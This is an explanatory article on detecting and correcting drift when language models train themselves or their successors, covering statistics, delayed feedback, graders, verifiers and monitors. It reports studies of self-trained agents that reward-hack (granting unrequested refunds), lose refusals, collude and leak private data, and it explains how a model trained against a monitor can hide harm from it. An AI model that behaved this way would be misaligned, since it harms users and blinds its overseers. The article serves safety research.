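A small held-out set of true answers can show when to stop training before a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their true answers to choose where to stop a majority-vote run that later collapsed. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was close to its maximum. Stopping there preserved the gains but did not correct any wrong votes, and peak performance was only about 75 percent of the final performance of the run trained on true answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that even elaborate self-verification often does worse than training supervised by an oracle.

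Returning to an earlier model removes a deviation but not its cause. If answers grow by 2 percent of the reference length each round and developers roll back whenever the excess reaches 10 percent, the excess will reach 10 percent again five rounds later. To prevent this, developers also have to change the data, the grader or the training settings.

### How many judgments it takes to see drift

Suppose human reviewers find 90 percent of a model's replies acceptable, and developers want to know if a later model has fallen to 88 percent. With a separate random sample of replies from each model, the number of judgments per model is about

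$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. The answer is about 3,800 judgments for each model. Detecting a fall to 85 percent takes about 680, and a fall to 89 percent about 14,700. If quality slips by half a point a round, a check with 680 judgments will not reliably detect the change until about round ten.

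*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing the results question by question. Suppose 4 percent of replies change from acceptable to unacceptable and 2 percent change the other way. The other 94 percent add no noise to the comparison, so about 1,200 prompts are enough to detect the net drop of 2 percentage points. If the developers stored the judgments of the earlier model's replies, they need only 1,200 new ones.

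Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when estimating uncertainty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, a check needs four times as many judgments as planned.

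An AI judge can reduce the human work by scoring every reply while people label a sample to correct its mistakes. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a result that this method can at best halve the number of human labels unless the judge is more accurate than the model under test. If a model helped to check itself, people would therefore still have to make at least 1,900 of the 3,800 judgments.

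Developers usually look at results as they arrive, but ordinary statistical tests do not account for this. If developers run 20 independent checks on an unchanged model, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Anytime-valid tests keep the overall rate at 5 percent no matter when developers look at the results or stop testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends these tests to audits in which the auditor chooses test cases along the way.

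One such test works like a series of bets. The developer starts with one dollar and, on each prompt where the two models' results differ, bets a third of the current money that the newer model did worse. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. With the 4 and 2 percent rates above, reaching 20 dollars takes about 900 prompts on average, roughly as many as a fixed-size test of the same one-sided question would need. If 12 percent of replies get worse and 2 percent get better, it takes only about 120. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the amount of testing adapts to the strength of the evidence.

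Using a check to choose between models makes its results less trustworthy. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true acceptance rate of 88 percent, and each gets an independent check of 1,000 judgments. The standard error is about one point, so the highest score will average about 90 percent, and the developers may think they have reversed the decline. Using the same prompts for every candidate reduces this inflation, but repeated selection favours models that happen to suit those prompts, so after many rounds the check acts as a weak grader inside the loop.

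*evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Developers can protect a held-out check by keeping a second set of prompts that they never use for choosing models, and by replacing prompts they have used often.

### Corrections based on old measurements

Human review takes time, and the model may go through several more rounds before the labels arrive. Let d be this delay in rounds, and suppose each round subtracts a fraction K of the deviation measured d rounds ago. Without bias or noise, the recurrence is

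$$x(t+1)=g\,x(t)-K\,x(t-d).$$

In a neutral loop (g = 1), the deviation dies out if K is positive and

$$K<2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right).$$

At this limit, the deviation oscillates at a constant amplitude, and above it the oscillations grow. The table also gives the largest K that removes a constant deviation without overshooting, which is dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹, or 1 when d is zero.

| Delay d | Stable for K below | No overshoot for K up to |
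|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Suppose a round takes one week and review takes two. Answers are 10 percent too long in the first three rounds, and developers then correct the full deviation in the latest labels each week (K = 1). Over the next eight rounds, the excess length is 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 and 40 percent. Each correction would have been right for the model the reviewers saw, but the developers apply it to a model that earlier corrections have already changed.

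A gentler correction with K at 0.15 avoids the swings but takes about eleven weeks to remove 90 percent of the original deviation. Alternatively, training can pause until the labels arrive. Each round then takes three weeks, but the delay is zero, and one full correction can remove the deviation.

If training amplifies deviations, a correction that is too weak or too strong will fail to stabilise the loop. With g = 1.1 and a delay of two rounds, K has to lie between 0.10 and about 0.59. With the same g and a delay of ten rounds, no value of K works. Developers would then have to review faster, slow the training or add an anchor that does not depend on new labels.

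Even with up-to-date labels, full corrections copy the check's sampling error into the model. In a neutral loop with no delay, a check with standard error s causes fluctuations with a standard deviation of s√(K/(2−K)), which is s at K = 1 and a third of s at K = 0.2. A check with 400 judgments and an acceptance rate of 90 percent has a standard error of 1.5 points, so correcting at K = 0.2 would leave fluctuations of only 0.5 points. But it would also leave a larger steady offset, since a constant bias b settles at b/K.

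### Fresh preferences in every round

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared ways to schedule preference labels for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied the labels in place of people. In the offline version, the original model wrote all the answer pairs. In the periodic version, the researchers trained a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons and used it to write the next pairs. In the online version, they updated the policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons.

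Fresh labels helped, and the researchers note that more frequent updates helped more. Their best method also chose the pairs whose outcome the reward model was least sure of. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the offline version's results with 200,000. The gain therefore came from choosing better comparisons as well as from fresh labels. The same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final win rates, so the tests measured how well the policy learned the simulator's preferences. They used general prompts and did not measure safety.

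Frequent labels alone did not guarantee stability. Earlier online methods collapsed after a certain amount of training, and returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate sacrificed performance. The training signal for each response is the predicted probability that it beats its alternative, minus one half, so the two signals in a pair sum to zero. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each signal. The KL penalty pulled the policy toward a moving average of its own weights, so the simulated preferences were the only fixed external reference in this loop.

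Labels can also go out of date within a round. Wolf and colleagues compared the score distributions of their trained reward models and the gold model that replaced human labellers. The distributions became more alike while the policy moved toward the kind of answers in the latest preference data, then diverged as the policy moved further away from those answers. This happened in all four rounds, most rapidly in the first. New labels at the start of each round may therefore not be enough if the policy changes a lot before the next batch.

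### Programs and other verifiers

A verifier accepts or rejects each sample, and the next model learns only from the accepted samples. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued that developers could keep scaling up with synthetic data if they verified it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out where such a loop ends up when the verifier is imperfect.

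They studied linear regression, in which a model with parameters θ predicts a number y from inputs x. The verifier has its own estimate θ_c and accepts a sample if y is close enough to the prediction from θ_c. Let E_k be the expected squared distance between θ_c and the model's parameters after k rounds. Yi and colleagues proved that, for a suitable retraining procedure,

$$E_k\le\rho^{2k}E_0+p\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}},$$

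where ρ is below one, p is the number of parameters, σ² is the noise variance and n_j is the number of accepted samples for each input direction in round j. If the number of samples keeps growing, the second term disappears and the model converges on θ_c.

Without a verifier, retraining leaves the parameters unchanged on average, which is a loop gain of one. Verification lowers the gain below one, so the parameters converge to θ_c. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the endpoint. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited samples, convergence takes several rounds.

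A biased verifier can help at first and do harm later. Suppose the true value of a parameter is zero, the model's estimate starts at −0.5, the verifier's estimate is 0.1, and each round removes a fifth of the distance between them. After eight rounds the model is almost exactly right, so a developer who judged the verifier by those rounds would see only improvement. In later rounds the model's estimate rises above zero and approaches 0.1.

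Yi and colleagues also tested verification on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and kept the 10% of its samples that a separate network, the verifier, rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the generator's FID, which is lower for better images, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier for that result was also trained on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, image quality plateaued earlier or declined.

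In a text experiment, a 135-million-parameter model wrote news summaries, and the researchers kept the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written ones. Over 15 rounds of training on the kept summaries, scores on test articles rose and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. In both experiments, the verifier used human data that the generator had not fully learned, so the loops improved by gaining outside information as well as by removing bad samples.

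Program tests and proof checkers are more dependable than a learned verifier, but only for the property they check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions, but it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. A program can likewise pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. With a reliable checker, the main risk comes from these gaps and from behaviour it was never designed to judge.

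### An outside model that comments on self-play

Self-play can make a model less safe while improving the skill being graded. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), a self-play method in which a model invents programming tasks and a program checks its solutions by running code. Self-play raised one 7-billion-parameter coding model's score on programming tests from 54.9 to 59.5, but it also raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 18.2 to 21.1 percent.

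Shi and colleagues added a supervisor to AZR and to R-Zero, the self-play method without human examples. The supervisor, a separate Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, comments on the proposed task, plan, reasoning, output and execution results. It may point out errors, risks and wasted steps, but may not supply correct answers or fixes. A summary of its comments goes into the instructions for later steps. The reward formula stays the same, so the supervisor influences the model mainly through these instructions.

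One of the safety tests measured resistance to reward hacking. Each case gave the model a history in which a shortcut, such as issuing refunds that customers had not asked for, earned high ratings, followed by a new request. GPT-5 judged whether the model took the shortcut. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model resisted. The static prompt contained general safety rules but no comments from the supervisor.

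| Model | Before self-play | After | With static prompt | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| AZR, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| AZR, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| AZR, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

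The test has only 41 cases, so each is worth 2.4 points. On Qwen3-8B, the supervisor beat unsupervised self-play by 16 cases, which is hard to attribute to chance. It had a two-case advantage on the 14-billion-parameter model and no advantage on the 3-billion-parameter model. On that smallest model, self-play also raised the success rate of harmful requests from 15.6 to 24.1 percent, and the supervisor lowered it only to 22.5 percent.

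Training could also improve one measure of safety while worsening another. On Qwen3-8B, R-Zero reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 19.2 to 12.8 percent, but resistance to reward hacking fell by almost half. Adding the supervisor reduced the success rate further, to 7.9 percent, and changed coding and mathematics scores by less than a point compared with ordinary R-Zero.

In the main runs, the supervisor reviewed every phase of every step. In further tests on two models, reviewing a random 30 to 40 percent brought most of the benefit, and going beyond 80 percent added very little. Strengthening the anchor in the simple recurrence has similarly diminishing returns. At g = 1, raising k from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the steady offset from 10b to 2.5b, and raising k further to 1 only reduces it to b.

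The most useful comments were about execution results, including how often solutions passed. Removing them worsened the five main measures by 14.3 percent on average, compared with 1.7 to 6.2 percent for each of the other phases. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a clearer summary of information the self-play system already had.

### When an outside AI grader counts as a reference

An AI grader is a fixed external reference only while its weights and instructions stay the same. A company that offers a model online may update it without changing the model's name. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a method for distinguishing changes in a grader from changes in the system it evaluates. A simple precaution is to have the grader rescore a stored set of old answers in every round. If those scores change by more than the grader's usual noise, the grader has changed.

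A fixed grader can also share the trained model's mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are wrong, and the grader detects only half of these errors. If each round of training halves the errors the grader detects and leaves the others alone, then after five rounds 5.2 percent of the answers are still wrong, but the grader finds errors in fewer than 0.2 percent. Both models share the other 97 percent or so of the remaining errors, and further rounds would not remove them.

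Shared mistakes are more likely when the grader and the trained model learned from similar data. *False Frontiers* (2026) warns that even six samples from one model can all contain the same error, and it changes which solver provides the feedback. The ANCHOR supervisor is separate from the models it supervises, but all of them belong to the Qwen family. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from another company, rated between 87 and 96 percent of the supervisor's sampled comments as correct. One human reviewer assessed the comments' relevance to safety and usefulness, but not their correctness. A more direct check would have several people judge the same answers from the latest model as the grader does, since a grader that was accurate on older answers may be less accurate on newer ones.

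Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this loss of accuracy in a model that both creates and evaluates images. The model's reward was its own confidence that an image matched the prompt. When the same changing weights produced the images and the reward, the score on GenEval, a test of how well images match prompts, fell by 9.4 points. When a frozen copy of the model provided the reward, the score still fell by 7.6 points. As the generator changed, the frozen grader's rank correlation with three outside scorers, taken as a panel, dropped from 0.76 to 0.18.

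Each update of the frozen grader on its own labels restored less agreement than the last, and the peak correlation after an update fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem either, because quality still fell at settings that allowed the model to learn. Having the outside panel score one image in sixteen did help. Training with a grader locked early on lowered the GenEval score from 49.5 to 44.9, while training with the panel's scores raised it to 54.4. A fuller version, which also scored noisy copies of each image and sent the panel the images on which the current and locked graders disagreed most, reached 60.2.

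More outside grading did not always improve results. When the panel scored every image, the GenEval score reached only 51.5, although the panel's ratings rose far more than they did with occasional scoring. The generator had apparently learned to raise the panel's ratings in ways that did not improve the match between image and prompt. Using a different outside model to judge that match directly for every image raised the GenEval score to 56.0.

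## Drift that the measurements do not show

Outside graders and held-out checks can correct only the traits they measure. A developer who tests coding ability every round won't learn from those tests whether the model still refuses to write malware. In control theory, this is a question of observability, or whether the measurements are enough to determine every part of the model's state that matters.

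### The rank test

Let x(t) list the model's deviations in n traits, and ignore bias and noise for now. The loop and its measurements are

$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,x(t).$$

The matrix A describes the effect of one round, including any anchor. Each row of C describes one measurement as a weighted sum of traits. The system is observable if the measurements y(0), y(1) and so on determine the starting state x(0). Since y(t) = CAᵗx(0), each round supplies more equations about the same starting state, but rounds after the first n add nothing new. The system is therefore observable exactly when

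$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}C\\ CA\\ \vdots\\ CA^{\,n-1}\end{pmatrix}=n.$$

If the rank is lower, the model can have a deviation that never affects any measurement, however long the developer keeps testing.

Suppose the two traits are task skill s and refusal of harmful requests r, and the developer measures only skill. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a_{ss}&a_{sr}\\a_{rs}&a_{rr}\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}C\\CA\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\a_{ss}&a_{sr}\end{pmatrix}.$$

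The rank is two only if a_sr is not zero, meaning a change in refusals must affect skill in the next round. An effect of skill on refusals is not enough. If gains in skill reduced refusals every round but refusals did not affect skill, the skill scores would be the same as if refusals had never changed.

A system can also pass the test and still be unobservable in practice. With a_ss = 0.9 and a_sr = 0.05, the developer could calculate the initial refusal deviation as (y(1) − 0.9y(0))/0.05. But if each skill score has a standard error of one percentage point, this estimate has a standard error of about 27 points. Testing refusals directly with 400 harmful prompts would give a standard error of at most 2.5 points. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows A, which is uncertain in a real training run.

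Integral drift is the hardest case. If every trait drifts independently at a gain of one, A is the identity matrix and CAᵗ equals C in every round. The stacked matrix then repeats the rows of C and has the same rank, so n drifting traits require n independent measurements. Repeating a test reduces noise but does not measure any additional traits, and two tests of the same skill count as one independent measurement.

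A developer might track only one score, the sum of skill and refusals. If skill is up by 5 points and refusals are down by 5, the score is unchanged, and at a gain of one it stays unchanged in later rounds. If the gains were 0.9 for skill and 1.1 for refusals, the score would fall by one point in the next round, and the developer could tell the two traits apart by their different rates of change.

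Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has called AI systems almost fully observable, and developers can read every weight. But to use the weights as a measurement, they would have to know which combinations make the model refuse a harmful request.

### Safety before and after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of hidden change in several published self-trained models. Four came from Absolute Zero, the self-play method for programming tasks that the ANCHOR study also used. Its reward depends on whether tasks are useful and solutions are correct, so it does not measure safety.

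The table shows percentages before and after self-training. The first three safety tests measure how often a judge considered the model's responses to harmful requests safe, and RedCode-Gen measures how often the model refused requests for malware. MATH-500 measures accuracy on math problems.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
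| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 to 59.5 | 59.0 to 56.3 | 75.4 to 69.2 | Not tested | 64.8 to 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 to 57.0 | 70.3 to 58.7 | 78.2 to 70.8 | Not tested | 66.2 to 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 to 63.5 | 70.0 to 59.3 | 82.1 to 72.7 | 31.3 to 0.6 | 54.0 to 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 to 60.8 | 55.3 to 45.0 | 73.4 to 67.7 | 32.5 to 5.0 | 54.8 to 78.6 |

Every model improved at mathematics, while all 14 safety results got worse. Some of the changes are small. The first model's fall of 4.5 points on HarmBench represents 18 of 400 answers and could be chance. The falls of six to nine points on SALAD-Bench are unlikely to be chance because it has over 21,000 questions. The 7-billion-parameter coding model refused about 50 of 160 malware requests before self-training and one afterwards.

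Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe responses trended gradually downward throughout. This resembles integral drift, although 200 steps are too few to tell whether the decline would have levelled off.

Two other self-trained agents became less safe. AgentGen creates simulated environments and trains on planning tasks within them. The version based on Llama 3.1 70B did worse than its starting model on 2,000 agent safety cases. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by working through tasks that a separate component generates, which get harder as the agent improves. On 140 risky computer tasks, the share that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent.

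SEAgent's unsafe completion rate partly measures skill, since an agent that can't use the software can't complete a harmful task with it. Self-training raised the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor from 13.0 to 40.5 percent, so some of the increase in unsafe completions may come from greater competence. Competence is unlikely to explain all of it, because a judge that rated the agent's intentions also found them less safe in most risk categories. Before self-training, the agent refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, and afterwards it began doing so.

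### Whether the feedback loop was the cause

These comparisons show that training changed the models, but they don't show that feedback between rounds caused the change. Shao and colleagues inspected the data that Absolute Zero generated for the 7-billion-parameter coding model and found ordinary programming tasks with no harmful content. They then collected every correct solution from self-play and trained the original model to imitate them. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5 percent to 52.25 percent, compared with 63.5 percent after self-play.

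The imitation run used a fixed dataset, so it had no loop, yet it did more damage than self-play. Shao and colleagues suggest that pressure to optimise task performance is the main cause, and cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In the simple recurrence, this would be a bias b that lowers refusals each round, not a gain above one. A loop can still make the problem worse, because it lets training continue without new data while nothing in the reward restores refusals. A direct test would compare self-play with the same amount of reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

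Training one evolved model on just 1,000 examples of safe preferences from outside the loop raised its HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, recovering about 70 percent of the points it had lost. Developers would have to repeat this correction in a continuing loop.

Self-training does not always weaken refusals. In the ANCHOR study, Shi and colleagues' baselines without a supervisor included the same self-play method applied to other versions of Qwen2.5. The average success rate of harmful requests rose in all three coding models, from 13.7 to 15.6 percent in the largest, but fell from 20.9 to 19.7 percent in the general 7-billion-parameter model. R-Zero lowered the rate in both models tested, from 20.1 to 16.0 percent in the smaller one.

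The three models that became harder to attack also lost the most resistance to reward hacking, which a developer who tested only harmful requests would have missed. Even two measures of harmful replies could move in opposite directions. In the general 7-billion-parameter model, harmful requests succeeded slightly less often, but the average harmfulness score of its answers rose from 1.76 to 1.84. Developers evidently need to measure these traits separately, as the identity-matrix case would suggest.

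### Agents that change without new weights

An agent can also change through what it stores between tasks. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 software problems over three rounds and save lessons from its successes. With those lessons in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 percent of malware requests, down from 99.4 percent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat the lessons as reference material raised refusals only to 66.9 percent.

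No weights changed in this experiment, so it is not evidence about self-training. Deleting the lessons would restore the original agent. The original prompt was a single line, so adding any long text about software work may have caused some of the effect, whatever lessons the text contained.

Such changes can be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent's safety every ten rounds for 100 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed, so a check at round 50 would have given no warning. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to associate refunds with high ratings.

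Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, also studied agents whose behavior changes with their history. Before each set of hard mathematics problems, a model worked through up to five easy ones, and the record stayed in its prompt. The model could use a coding tool, which used more resources than reasoning alone but helped with hard problems. One version of Qwen3-4B had already learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning. After five easy problems, its tool use on hard ones fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. The accuracy of the version without this training fell only from 54.8 to 50.3 percent, which left it more accurate than the trained version.

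Accuracy on the easy problems barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have seen no sign that the agent had stopped using a tool it needed for other problems.

In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. In one version, collusion multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if at least t agents joined in and by 0.8 if fewer did, while abstaining left it unchanged. An agent that wants the highest average capital should therefore collude whenever success is more likely than not. With t = 4, success is more likely than not when each of the other seven colludes with a probability above about 36 percent, and with t = 6 the figure is about 64 percent. Above these tipping points collusion encourages more collusion, and below them it dies out.

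Over three rounds, collusion among the agents increased when t was 2 or 4 and decreased when it was 6 or 8. Training against collusion had cut the initial rate at t = 4 from 76.8 to as little as 35.7 percent, but the rate then rose again. Han and colleagues measured tool use, collusion and, in a bargaining game, whether agents kept to their assigned roles. They did not test whether agents refused harmful requests, and the agents' weights did not change during the rounds.

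Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) test cause and effect better in *SEABENCH*, again without changing weights. They gave a simulated personal assistant ordinary tasks and let it update either its instructions, memory procedures or tools. They then froze it and tested whether those updates caused privacy violations or other unsafe behaviour in later tasks. They compared it with a second agent that used the same underlying model but could not modify itself.

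The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed agents failed none. This greatly overstates the usual difference, because a program had repeatedly rewritten the tests to find cases where only the self-modifying agent failed. Across all the candidate tests produced in that search, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24 percent). Even this gap may be larger than on ordinary tasks, since the search targeted such failures.

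The pairing still supports the conclusion that self-modification caused some of the failures. On the final tests, agents that could change their tools failed most often, at 56 percent, compared with 39 percent for agents that could change their instructions and 37 percent for those that could change their memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, not by default. Self-modification also raised task completion from 35.7 to 47.2 percent, so a developer measuring only completion would have seen an improvement.

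### A drift index for repeated revision

A monitor can feed back into a run by stopping it or changing its settings. *SAHOO* does the first with its Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's current output with its original output:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}.$$

The semantic part uses a numerical representation of the text to measure how far its meaning has moved. The lexical part compares word frequencies, and the structural part compares features such as length and layout. The distributional part measures how far recent outputs, as a group, have moved from the original ones. If the four parts were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the index would be about 0.35. The run stops if the index exceeds 0.44, a threshold based on a small calibration set.

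In cycle c, the model θ_c answers a prompt π, and the program measures the answer's quality and its drift from the original model θ_0:

$$y_c=\theta_c(\pi),\qquad \Delta_c=\Delta(\theta_0,\theta_c).$$

A new prompt then lists problems for the model to fix, and the result of applying it counts as the next model, θ_{c+1}. But the procedure improves answers through prompts instead of training new weights, so it is closer to repeated revision than to a loop in which each model trains its successor.

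The quality score rose by 18.3 percent for code, 16.8 percent for mathematics and 3.8 percent for truthfulness over up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. There was no comparison run without a monitor, so these results cannot show whether monitoring kept drift low or drift would have stayed low anyway.

The paper's convergence figures are inconsistent. In one sentence, it reports that 27.5 percent of tasks converged but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5 percent. Elsewhere, it reports that 72.5 percent did not converge. It also reports a total of 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 per task, although tasks were supposed to stop once they converged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how quickly such a process converges.

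The index also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, since it rises whether a right answer replaces a wrong one or a wrong answer replaces a right one. On the truthfulness tasks, separate checks found 170 violations, including 91 fabrications, while the average index was only 0.354. A fabricated date may barely change a paragraph's meaning, vocabulary or layout. *SAHOO* also acknowledges that measuring distance from the original model may not reveal any misalignment already present in that model.

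### A controller inside the training run

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, used a drift monitor to adjust actual weight training. A frozen preference model compared each of eight responses to a prompt along three dimensions. These corresponded roughly to helpfulness versus verbosity, factual accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness. The monitor calculated each dimension's share α of the total variation in scores, then compared the shares with their initial values:

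$$D(t)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\alpha(t)\,\|\,\alpha(0)\bigr).$$

The idea is that a policy exploiting one dimension will produce responses that vary mostly along that dimension. When D exceeds 0.2, the controller multiplies each dimension's weight by the square root of α(0)/α(t), then rescales the weights so they average one. It also increases the KL penalty by half, up to a limit. When D falls back below the threshold, both settings gradually return to normal.

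For example, if the three shares start equal and become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, D is about 0.30. The controller lowers the weight of the first dimension to 0.54 and raises that of the third to 1.44, while the second stays near 1, so the next updates reward the first dimension less.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs (passes through the data), using preference models of two sizes. The table gives its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

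| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

Performance levelled off near its peak with the controller, but without it peaked in the second epoch and then fell by eight or nine points. Stopping the uncontrolled run with the larger preference model after two epochs would have kept almost all the benefit, with a win rate of 55.9 percent compared with the controlled run's best of 56.8 percent.

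The measured drift does not fully explain these differences. In the uncontrolled run with the larger preference model, D was about 0.04 at the end of the second epoch and 0.11 at the end of the third, well below the threshold. Yet the two versions differed by two points in the second epoch and almost four in the third. D may have crossed the threshold briefly between these measurements, or part of the gap may be chance variation between runs.

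With a more sensitive monitor, set to a threshold of 0.05, the win rate after three epochs was 52.4 percent, slightly below the 52.8 percent without any controller. A policy that is learning normally may also vary more along one dimension for a while, and correcting this too early prevents useful learning.

The monitor can also miss drift. It compares the spread of scores, so if all eight responses became less safe by the same amount, D might not change. Qualities that the preference model does not represent cannot affect D. Umer and colleagues acknowledge this second limit and offer no proof that the controlled loop converges. Their tests measured judged answer quality, so they do not show that the controller preserves safety, even though one of the three dimensions concerns safety.

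### When a monitor becomes a training target

If the reward penalises bad monitor readings, training favours any change that improves the reading, whether or not it improves the behaviour. Suppose a model's harmful behaviour is h, and the amount that it hides from the monitor is c, so the reading is

$$m=h-c.$$

The model starts with harm h = 10 and hiding c = 0, so the reading is accurate. Suppose hiding is easier to learn, so each step reduces harm by 0.1 and increases hiding by 0.9. After ten steps the reading is zero, but h is still 9. The monitor was a good measure of harm until training on it destroyed that relationship. In terms of the rank test, training pushed the model toward a combination of traits that the monitor cannot distinguish from good behaviour.

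Something similar probably happened to Chen and Pan's image generator when the outside panel scored every image.

A monitor used only to select models creates a weaker form of the same pressure. Suppose 20 percent of training runs produce a harmful change, and the monitor misses 30 percent of those and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the others. About 8 percent of the models that pass are then harmful. This is an improvement, but the monitor has already missed all the remaining harmful models, so testing them with it again may reveal little.

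Umer and colleagues' controller avoids the most direct version of this problem because it adjusts the reward weights and never rewards the policy for a low D. Developers can also use a monitor to block outputs or end a run, without training on its readings. If they do train on the readings, they need an independent measurement that they keep out of training and model selection.

### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

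Written reasoning can provide such a measurement because it may reveal a risk before the model acts. Das and colleagues built a monitor for the reasoning of one assistant model, Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its own instructions or memory, but only 55 percent when the agent had changed its tools. An agent can reason harmlessly about calling a tool whose code exposes private data, so a developer would also have to inspect the tool or its output. The agents had not been trained against this monitor, and such training could make it less reliable.

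Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete measurement of frontier models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that these models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning reveals. The institute also concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

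Measurements of a model's internal activity could detect risks that its written reasoning leaves out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) described progress at Anthropic on tools that translate this activity into text. Monitors based on such tools already run in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

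## Whether feedback can preserve alignment through repeated self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build their own successors, so one round can change a model's abilities, values and response to testing at once. Much early alignment theory assumed that developers would have to give the first model almost exactly the right values because they would be unable to correct errors later. In February 2025, Beren Millidge argued that this view overlooks feedback control.

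### Steering instead of aiming

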